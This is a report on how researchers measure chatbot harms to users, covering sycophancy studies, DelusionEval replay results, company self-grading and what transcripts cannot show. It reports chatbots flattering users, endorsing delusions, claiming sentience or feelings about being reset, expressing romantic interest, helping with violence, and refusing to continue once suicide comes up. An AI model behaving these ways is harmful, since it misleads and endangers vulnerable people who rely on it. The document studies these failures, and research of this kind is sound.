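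These results are consistent with the experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers more highly. But they are weaker evidence, because users choose which conversations to rate and the team couldn't observe how the same person would have rated a different reply. A user may have liked a conversation for its warmth or its help with a letter rather than for the part that Opus flagged.

Training models on such ratings may teach them to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model, which scores replies during training by how much people are expected to like them. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and sampled 32 replies to each. On these prompts, picking the replies with the highest scores barely changed the share that were disempowering, which suggests the scores did little to encourage or discourage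 the behaviour.

In the feedback data, moderate or severe potential also became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released. The share rose within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people leaving feedback may have changed. If better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will complain about broken code, and personal conversations will make up more of the feedback even if the conversations themselves haven't changed.

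### Sycophancy in personal guidance

To study personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

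Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked Claude's replies for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It classed 9% of the conversations as sycophantic overall, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typically, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

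A larger share of conversations about spirituality were sycophantic, but more of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. Based on the published percentages, there were about 1,100 of these, a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the study. Anthropic therefore focused on relationships when it trained its next models, which it then tested on recorded conversations.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user didn't. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, where users pushed back 21% of the time, against an average of 15% in other domains. That difference in pushback accounts for only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9) of the roughly 18-point gap in sycophancy between relationships and the other domains. Either Claude gives in to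 pushback far more easily when the subject is a relationship, or something else matters more, such as hearing only one side of the story.

It is also unclear how much pushback contributes to the doubling. One of the four criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that one only if somebody challenges it. Conversations with pushback may also be longer, giving Claude more chances to flatter. The SAFE-Teen experiment is better evidence that pushback makes chatbots worse, because the researchers assigned the pushback.

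### Matching logs to surveys

Companies can also ask users how they are doing and compare the answers with those users' logs. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the start of such work with a university partner. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily, according to the New York Times article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

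The newest study of this type is Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2, 2026). Participants' wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, such as how deliberately they used it, than to how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

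This is mildly reassuring about typical users, although 72% of the first group didn't take part in the second survey, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to drop out. The study is also too small to show much about rare crises. If 0.15% of Claude users showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users in a given week, a sample of 2,192 would include about three such users.

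### Why the companies' percentages can't be compared

The figures in the next table do not show that Claude is more dangerous than ChatGPT, or that Claude got worse between December and April, although a newspaper could compare them and draw either conclusion.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week, October 2025 | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent |
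| About 0.3% | Claude conversations, December 2025 | Severe vulnerability of the user |
| 8% | Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, December 2025 | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any type |
| 25% | Claude conversations seeking relationship guidance, March and April 2026 | Sycophantic behaviour by Claude |

The first two figures describe users' situations, and the other two describe what happened between the user and Claude. Severe vulnerability is also a much broader category than suicidal planning, since it can include domestic violence, bereavement and financial collapse. Rates also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania is seven times as high for users as for messages.

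The 8% and 25% figures come from the same company and both concern relationships, but they can both be right. The 8% figure covers all conversations about relationships and lifestyle, including those where nobody asks for advice. It also excludes mild cases, and the disempowerment study's scale counts a little flattery as mild. Sonnet 4.5 did not exclude mild cases when it judged sycophancy in April.

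Differences in users add to the problem. In late November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document about people seeking life advice from ChatGPT. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 15% of chats seek such advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is roughly 7% of all ChatGPT conversations. The equivalent share in Anthropic's guidance study is 12% of 6%, or about 0.7%.

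Claude may really have fewer users who ask about relationships, since so many use it for programming. But OpenAI's category covers all kinds of interpersonal problems, so it may include a quarrel with a boss, which Anthropic would count under careers. Even one company's categories can be hard to reconcile. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, cites OpenAI data in which "practical advice" makes up 28.1% of requests, nearly twice the share for life advice.

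### Can companies grade themselves?

Critics object that the companies set the standard, apply it and choose what to publish. sofiaqt, in *OpenAI data shows millions of ChatGPT users exhibit signs of psychological distress*, complains that OpenAI published its figures without an outside audit or a disclosed method. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI described its approach and consulted more than 170 clinicians. But the announcement doesn't give the full definitions or the detectors' error rates, so nobody outside the company could repeat the count.

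OpenAI also uses the same guides to train and grade its models. A compliance rate of 92% therefore mainly shows that the model has learned OpenAI's rules. If a rule is wrong, such as one about whether to challenge a delusion, a model that follows it will score well but may still harm people.

Both of Anthropic's conversation studies used Claude to judge Claude. A judge trained by the same company may miss the same problems as the chatbot, and rate a reply as balanced because it would have written the same one. It may also be too strict. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to report a problem, however small, when asked to look for one. Researchers would need human labels to determine which error is larger.

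The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the data. Anthropic has published the full prompts and error checks from its disempowerment study, so outsiders can dispute the definitions or run the same prompts on WildChat. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026 and developed with more than 80 licensed experts, is also open to outsiders, but it is a test set, so it can't measure how often ChatGPT's real replies are bad.

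Companies don't always examine the conversations they have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in The New York Times that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, and disturbing conversations went unnoticed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it goes through.

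Companies do publish unflattering numbers, but often when they can also report an improvement. OpenAI disclosed that the previous GPT-5 had followed the company's rules in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations when it could report 92% for the new version. Anthropic published the 25% rate of sycophancy on relationships together with an improvement in newer models. The disempowerment study is a partial exception because it reported a worsening trend without a fix. An OpenAI employee, not the company, gave the Times the document on life advice, which also contained a warning from OpenAI's researchers that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. Outsiders can't know how many similar findings remain unpublished.

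The companies' figures are good evidence that crises and sycophantic replies happen often enough to worry about, because a company has little reason to invent them. But the figures are much weaker evidence that one chatbot is safer than another, or that a problem is nearly solved.

### What outside access would add

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on its usage data: a lab at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company believes this was a first for public, independent research. Each group wrote its own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups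 were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. They did so most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions. In the Oxford group's early results, users pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed and were more positive when it was warm. This suggests one reason a company that wants satisfied users might end up with a sycophantic chatbot, although the result doesn't establish whether users were reacting to Claude or Claude to them. METR studied how much time programmers save. None of the three groups set out to measure how Claude treats people in crisis.

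The outside researchers also could not check Claude's answers against the conversations, because they received only categories and totals. They could test their questions on WildChat, whose transcripts they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

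According to the appendix, Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one in each, so they should include an option for "nothing notable". Group names also tend to reflect the worst conversations in the group. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories, not these groups, to measure how common a harm is. The 0.076% in the disempowerment study comes from fixed categories, but the finding that sycophantic agreement was the most common route to distorted beliefs comes from group descriptions, so it deserves more caution.

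Sharma and colleagues ask for interviews, randomised trials, comparisons between companies' models, and analyses that follow users across several conversations. They also want standard tests so people can compare chatbots before choosing one. Anthropic's guidance team wants to interview people after they receive advice, to learn whether they followed it and whom they would otherwise have asked.

An outside team with access to two companies' logs could already clear up some of the confusion by applying one codebook to random samples from both and having people label some of each chatbot's replies. The team could then publish the share of replies to suicidal users that were bad, a figure OpenAI's announcement omitted. Anthropic's pilot shows that a company can let outsiders choose the questions, but it was slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

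## Can old conversations be used to test new models?

The chatbot replies in public transcripts go out of date as companies replace their models, but the users' messages still show how people describe a crisis or a strange belief. Researchers can reuse those messages by replaying the conversations with a newer model.

### How replay works

Suppose a man told a chatbot, over ten messages, that his neighbours signal to each other with their porch lights. Researchers would replay the conversation like this:

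1. They cut the transcript at one of the man's messages and remove everything after it.
2. They give the new model the text up to that point. This includes the old chatbot's replies, which the new model treats as its own.
3. The new model writes one reply, and a person or an LLM judge scores it.
4. The researchers set that reply aside, go back to the original transcript and cut it at the man's next message. The new model now sees the old chatbot's reply where its own would have been.

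The ten messages give ten separate tests, which are the same for every model.

### DelusionEval

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval, published in August 2026, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They split the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and searched for windows in which the original chatbot often showed one of 16 behaviours. Eight team members read these and kept up to 50 per behaviour. The total across all behaviours was 677, but only 589 windows were distinct because some were used for more than one behaviour.

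Fourteen of the behaviours are undesirable and cover sycophancy, delusional content, the chatbot's relationship with the user and help with harm. The other two, discouraging self-harm and violence, are desirable. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scored each new reply and, as a baseline, each original one. Its agreement with human labels for these behaviours, measured by kappa, was only 0.51, so small differences between models mean little.

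The team tested 16 models, the newest from spring 2026. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour for five of them.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
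| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Helps with or encourages violence | 14.6% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

Newer and larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%), and GPT-5.4 claimed sentience more often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (9.7%). In one window, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 wrote that the user had made it feel what it is like to be reset. Letting GPT-5.4 reason longer before replying made no clear difference.

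A model can also show few undesirable behaviours and still be of little use to someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in 5.7%.

GPT-5.4 scored 70% for discouraging self-harm, but the team scored the reply to every user message in these windows, and some of those messages may not have called for discouragement. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 failed suicidal users 30% of the time. Comparing models' scores is more informative than looking at one model's score alone, although the windows for this behaviour come from only six people.

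GPT-5.4 did worse with longer histories. When the team added 350 earlier messages to the windows, the share of replies that did not discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same windows, since many have fewer than 350 messages before them. But across the behaviours, longer histories still went with more delusional and relationship content after the team adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Tests that use 20 messages may therefore make a model look safer than it is after a whole night of conversation.

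### Picking past failures

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies in DelusionEval's windows, and 85.4% of the original replies endorsed delusions. When Moore and colleagues replayed the windows with GPT-4o, 36.7% of the new replies did. They expected a drop because they had chosen the windows for their bad replies. A model's replies vary by chance, so a set chosen for being bad will include some that were worse than the model's usual replies, and new ones will tend to be better (regression to the mean).

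Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic in 10% of its replies to easy messages and 40% of its replies to hard ones, and users send equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 25%, and 80% of its sycophantic replies are to hard messages. If researchers keep only the messages that got a sycophantic reply and send them to the same chatbot again, it will be sycophantic in 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%, of its new replies. Sycophancy appears to have fallen from 100% to 34% even though the chatbot has not changed.

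The old model's fresh replies are therefore a better baseline than its original ones. GPT-5.4 still looks far better than GPT-4o against that baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions in 32.1% of replies, which looks like a big improvement on the 85.4% in the original replies but is hardly better than the 36.7% in GPT-4o's fresh ones.

The same problem affects Anthropic's stress test of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company selected conversations about personal guidance that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then had the new models continue them. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and both new models improved across the other subjects.

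The test is deliberately difficult. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model given flattering replies that look like its own is more likely to keep flattering the user. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. The test's rates can't be compared with rates from live use, such as the 25% of relationship conversations in which Claude was sycophantic.

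Continuing a bad conversation makes the test harder for the new model, but selecting past failures makes some improvement likely. If Opus 4.6 also wrote fresh replies, as Anthropic's description suggests, the older models' chance failures no longer give Opus 4.7 an advantage. But the test would still over-represent messages that the older models tend to handle badly. In the example above, a new chatbot that was also sycophantic in 25% of its replies overall, but struggled with different messages, would be sycophantic in about 25% of its replies on this test, against 34% for the old one, even though it was no less sycophantic in general.

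Researchers can avoid this by choosing conversations based on what the user wrote, regardless of how the old model replied. For example, they could include every conversation in which someone asks whether to leave a partner. Anthropic had also trained the new models on invented scenarios based on how users push back in such conversations. It says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

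Anthropic published an earlier stress test on conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles in December 2025. The table compares the share of appropriate replies in that test with the results of two tests the company wrote itself.

| Model | Single messages showing clear risk | Written scenarios with several turns | Replay of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
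| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models differ little on single messages but widely on the replayed conversations. Some of the larger gap could again come from selection, if Opus 4.1 wrote the replies in some of the conversations that went badly.

To test for sycophancy, Anthropic replayed a broad set of older conversations, not just ones where a model had failed. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some conversations may have needed little correction, so the 10% is hard to interpret by itself. But when another Claude model played the user, all three had scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A model can apparently avoid flattery in a new conversation but fail to correct it in an existing one. Anthropic thinks Haiku did best because its training emphasised pushback, which some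 testers found excessive.

### Do replayed rates match real ones?

OpenAI can check whether old conversations predict how a new model will behave because it has both those conversations and the new model's live traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with one model and replayed them with its successor. They used the results to predict the rates of 20 kinds of undesired reply, then measured the real rates after release.

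According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in predicting how often it would use a search tool as a calculator. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall, but replay came closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

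Outsiders don't have recent ChatGPT logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat's first release. They replayed these with five newer OpenAI models and measured how often the models gave 19 kinds of undesired reply, including bad replies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The rates were typically within a factor of about three of those in real use, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

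A predicted rate of 3 in 1,000 could easily be 1 or 9 in reality. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but WildChat can't show which of two chatbots fails less often when their rates are close. About two thirds of the sampled conversations also had no more than two user messages, so they are a poor test of slow delusional spirals. And an LLM judge labelled both the replayed and the real replies. If it wrongly passes a certain kind of bad reply, it will do so in both, and the rates will still match.

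### User messages without their history

Some researchers reuse only the user's words. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) drew 2,046 texts from 12 public datasets about mental health and sent them to five models. Many of the texts had never been messages to a chatbot. The datasets include counselling transcripts and forum posts, and some of the conversations are synthetic. Where a source had several turns, the team joined the user's messages into one and dropped the replies.

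GPT-4o mini classified each text as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. Every model replied to each text three times, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Across all texts, between 0.26% and 2.79% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. But 60% of the texts involved no crisis, so these averages understate how often the models replied harmfully to people at risk.

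| Model (all from 2024 or 2025) | Harmful replies, all texts | Suicidal thoughts (380 texts) | Self-harm (139 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

These results describe models that are now at least a year old, several of them small, cheap versions. The difference between Grok 4 Fast and the others is large enough to be real. Some of the smaller differences may not be, since the judge, GPT-4o mini, came within one point of human raters only 84% of the time. GPT-4o mini also scored its own replies, though it gave them the lowest average of the five models.

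All five models had trouble with indirect messages. One user wrote that they had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini assumed they were leaving a job and told them to return their laptop. In a real conversation, earlier messages might have made the meaning obvious. Replaying an old conversation keeps those messages, so it better tests whether a model can use them.

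### The recorded user can't answer back

The main weakness of replay is that the recorded user was responding to the old model. Suppose the old chatbot told the man who suspected his neighbours that he had uncovered a pattern, and he replied that he would start keeping a log. A new model might have asked how he was sleeping instead, but his next recorded message would still be about the log, and the new model would have to continue as if it had encouraged him.

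Replay can make a new model look worse than it is. If the model has a 20% chance at each turn of persuading the man to drop the subject, only about 13% (0.8⁹) of its conversations would still be about his delusion at the tenth turn, but replay tests the tenth turn as often as the first. Replay can also make a model look better than it is, because the researchers discard each new reply. If the model exaggerates slightly in every message, the exaggerations never build on each other.

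Williams and colleagues measured part of the problem by having GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations: ones people had held with GPT-5.2, and ones people later held with GPT-5.4 itself. In the worst-affected category, the rates differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions. These results are reassuring for ordinary traffic and two closely related models, but they are weaker evidence about delusional spirals, where GPT-4o may have spent weeks shaping what the user believed.

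A simulated user can respond to the new model, so the conversation can develop differently from the original. But the simulated user's responses may be unrealistic, as earlier comparisons with real users found. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital, while ChatGPT replied as though this were normal.

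Replay is better for testing how a model responds once a real person has reached a dangerous point, while simulation is better for testing whether the model would have let them reach that point. A team could also combine the two by starting from a real history and having a simulated user continue it for a few turns. The simulated user would then have a real person's style and problem to imitate, though its messages would still be guesses at what that person would have said.

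### Chat apps and APIs

Researchers usually replay conversations through an API, but most people use an app, which may add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether this difference matters. They started conversations with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects, using ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface and through the API. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. An LLM wrote the user's messages, and research assistants pasted them into ChatGPT by hand.

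Two assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, giving more points for stronger cases. ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of bad behaviour per turn through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 averaged 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the chat interface, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher who used only the API would have exaggerated how much better ChatGPT-5 was. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were 14 conversations per version and the simulated user's messages depended on earlier replies.

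Moore and colleagues suggest that, besides selection, DelusionEval's GPT-4o scores may be low because the replay lacked app features that made the original chatbot worse. The Princeton audit complicates this explanation, because it found that GPT-4o did worse without the app. But the audit used temporary chats, so it doesn't rule out an effect of memory. The model version could also have mattered. Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT, including in an April 2025 update that it withdrew because it was too flattering.

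Even the same API can change. In an August 2025 benchmark, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these 14 openings. When the Princeton team tested it in October, it showed more good behaviour than bad. Replay results should therefore be reported with the date and exact model version, and they may be a poor guide to the chatbot people use two months later.

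### Has the model seen the transcript before?

Anyone can download WildChat, so its conversations have probably entered the training data of many newer models. A model might then repeat a reply it has learned, or handle a crisis it saw in training better than a new one. Developers could also train on conversations they know researchers use as tests.

Sheahan and Carroll's study offers some reassurance. If OpenAI's models had behaved far better on WildChat because they had seen it before, the predicted rates should have been consistently far too low, and they were not. But Sheahan and Carroll did not test for overlap with training data, and they compared predicted rates with live traffic only for OpenAI's models.

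Researchers could check whether a model was trained on the test conversations by replaying some from before and some from after its training data ends. ShareTrawl's weekly updates could supply the recent ones. A model that does much better on the older conversations may have been trained on them, though people's questions also change over time.

Restricting access lowers the risk. Moore and colleagues share their 20-message windows only with researchers who sign a data use agreement. They withhold the longer histories because they could not reliably remove everything that might identify the participants, so other teams can't repeat the test in which GPT-5.4 became less likely to discourage self-harm.

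## What can a transcript not show?

Researchers see only the text, whether they read an old conversation or replay it with a new model. How dangerous a reply was often depends on facts that aren't in the text.

### Five missing facts

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he has slept three hours a night all week, feels wonderful, and wants to leave his job to start a company. The chatbot congratulates him and drafts a resignation letter.

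A reader of a transcript doesn't know who the user is. Suppose a man says he has been in high spirits and sleeping little for a week, and the chatbot replies cheerfully. If he has bipolar disorder, this may be the start of a manic episode, and the reply is much more dangerous than it looks. If he has a new baby and has already found investors, a rater who is watching for mania will probably judge the reply too harshly.

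The reader also can't check his story. He may have left out that he has no savings, which makes the reply look safer than it was. Or he may be a novelist trying out a character, with no plan to resign himself. People often make things up on companion apps. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the current version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, found romantic role-play in 68.0% of donated Character.AI sessions and "risky and dark" role-play in 30.7%.

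A transcript usually ends before the user acts on the reply. Suppose a chatbot helps a man write a resignation letter. If he thanks it and logs off, the conversation looks like a success, even if he resigns that evening and regrets it within a month. The reply can also look more dangerous than it turned out to be, because he may never send the letter. Anthropic could identify "actualized" harm only when users returned to the conversation and mentioned it, for instance by expressing regret.

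Even a full record of the user's next year wouldn't show what he would have done without the chatbot. If he had already decided to resign, the chatbot changed only the wording of his letter, and a reader who blames it for his resignation overstates its effect. But if he would otherwise have called his sister, and she would have told him to get some sleep first, then even a neutral reply did some harm by replacing that call.

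A single transcript also leaves out his other conversations. If he told the chatbot about his diagnosis last month and it can access earlier chats, it had good reason to be careful, and its reply was worse than it looks. But the chatbot may have spent an hour the day before urging him to see a doctor, until he opened a new chat to get a different answer. A reader who has only the second chat will think the chatbot never warned him.

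These errors don't necessarily cancel out in a large sample, because people have more reason to leave out some facts than others.

### When distress and heavy use rise together

Suppose a log shows that a woman chatted for 20 minutes a day in January and three hours a day in March, and that her messages became more despairing over the same period. At least three explanations fit, and more than one may be true.

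| Explanation | How it might happen | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes distress | She chats late into the night, sleeps badly and stops seeing friends | People whom researchers randomly assign to chat more become more distressed than those assigned to chat less |
| Distress causes use | She becomes depressed and finds the chatbot easier to talk to than people | In regular surveys, distress rises before use does, and use falls when treatment helps |
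| A third event causes both | She loses her job in February, which leaves her miserable and with empty afternoons | Among people with the same recent life events, heavy users are no more distressed than light users |

A third event can by itself create a strong link between heavy chatbot use and distress. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have just lost their jobs. Of these, 60% are distressed and 60% are heavy users. Of the other 900, 10% are distressed and 10% are heavy users. Within each group, heavy users are no more likely than light users to be distressed. But across all 1,000, 45 of the 150 heavy users (30%) are distressed, compared with 105 of the 850 light users (12%). A researcher who doesn't know about the job losses could easily blame the chatbot.

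The dates in a log may not show whether distress or heavy use came first, because people can be distressed for weeks before they tell a chatbot. Regular surveys are a better way to study the order. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. So the evidence for each direction depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

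Dunigan Folk, who worked on the study, said that isolation and chatbot use each had a small effect on the other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. He also warned that other changes in people's lives could be causing both. His team tracked major life events, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), and such data could help test that explanation.

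Random assignment largely rules out the second and third explanations, because chance decides who chats. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an experiment with 12,365 French adults. Half had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, ate alone more often, and spent less time with friends and family.

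This is good evidence that chatbot use can cause loneliness, which a reader of those pleasant conversations might not have suspected. But the effect is an average across adults who had been told to chat. For a woman who is already in despair and chooses to use a chatbot, the effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

### Whole conversations and states of mind

Some of what raters miss is in the transcript but spread over hundreds of turns. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an opinion article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests focus too much on single replies or the end of short, scripted conversations. Users tend to drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. The article compares current testing to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

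Suppose two conversations about a delusion both end with the chatbot recommending a doctor, but in one it gently questioned the belief from the second turn, while in the other it first confirmed the belief for eight turns. A test that scores only the last reply would rate them equally safe.

Morrin and colleagues want evaluations to record when the chatbot first confirms a delusion, whether it corrects itself when challenged, and whether it keeps offering help. Researchers could also measure how many turns typically pass before the first sign of high risk. Many multi-turn tests stop at five turns, so the article recommends checking their results against much longer conversations.

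Even reading the whole conversation doesn't reveal the user's state of mind. Two people can write similar things when one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while people whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. Harm can also develop without any unsafe replies, if the user stops sleeping or withdraws from other people.

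A reply that looks safe may still have bad effects. Many chatbots refuse to continue once a user mentions suicide, and a rater could easily count that as a success. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with worse outcomes. This doesn't prove that chatbot refusals are harmful, but researchers can't tell from the transcript whether they are, because it ends at the refusal.

Morrin and colleagues therefore propose asking people after each conversation how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track participants' sleep and behaviour. Morrin and colleagues also call for clinicians to report episodes they suspect involve chatbots, and for researchers to link donated transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions, changes in medication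 and self-harm.

The article contains no new data, but the case for assessing whole conversations is strong. SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval both found that chatbots behaved worse as conversations grew longer. The reporting system alone would achieve less than Morrin and colleagues hope. They want it to provide "denominators and effect sizes", but clinicians would report only people who became ill, not similar users who stayed well.

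### OpenAI and MIT's combined study

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined logs, surveys and an experiment. OpenAI describes the log study as an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The full report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives about 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations. The nearly 40 million "interactions" therefore seem to be classifications, about 12 per conversation.

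An LLM first checked each conversation for five broad signs, such as loneliness and dependence. If it found one, it applied narrower labels, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning anyone who had ranked among the 1,000 most active on at least one day. OpenAI also showed both groups a pop-up survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the users' accounts.

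The survey responses matched the logs where the team could compare them. Among about 400 people who answered the survey and whose conversations were mostly in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This suggests that the labels measure something real. But most of the survey questions were about how people saw ChatGPT, not whether their lives had got better or worse.

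Over three months, the emotional content of most heavy users' ChatGPT conversations stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the experiment, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

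Transcripts alone cannot show whether speaking to a chatbot makes people more emotional. In ordinary use, most emotional labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made people more emotional, and ChatGPT's own messages were more emotional in text than in either voice. They conclude that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

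The engaging voice also produced more emotional replies than the neutral one, but its users did not end up worse off. A rater who treated emotional replies as a sign of harm would have wrongly ranked the engaging voice as more harmful.

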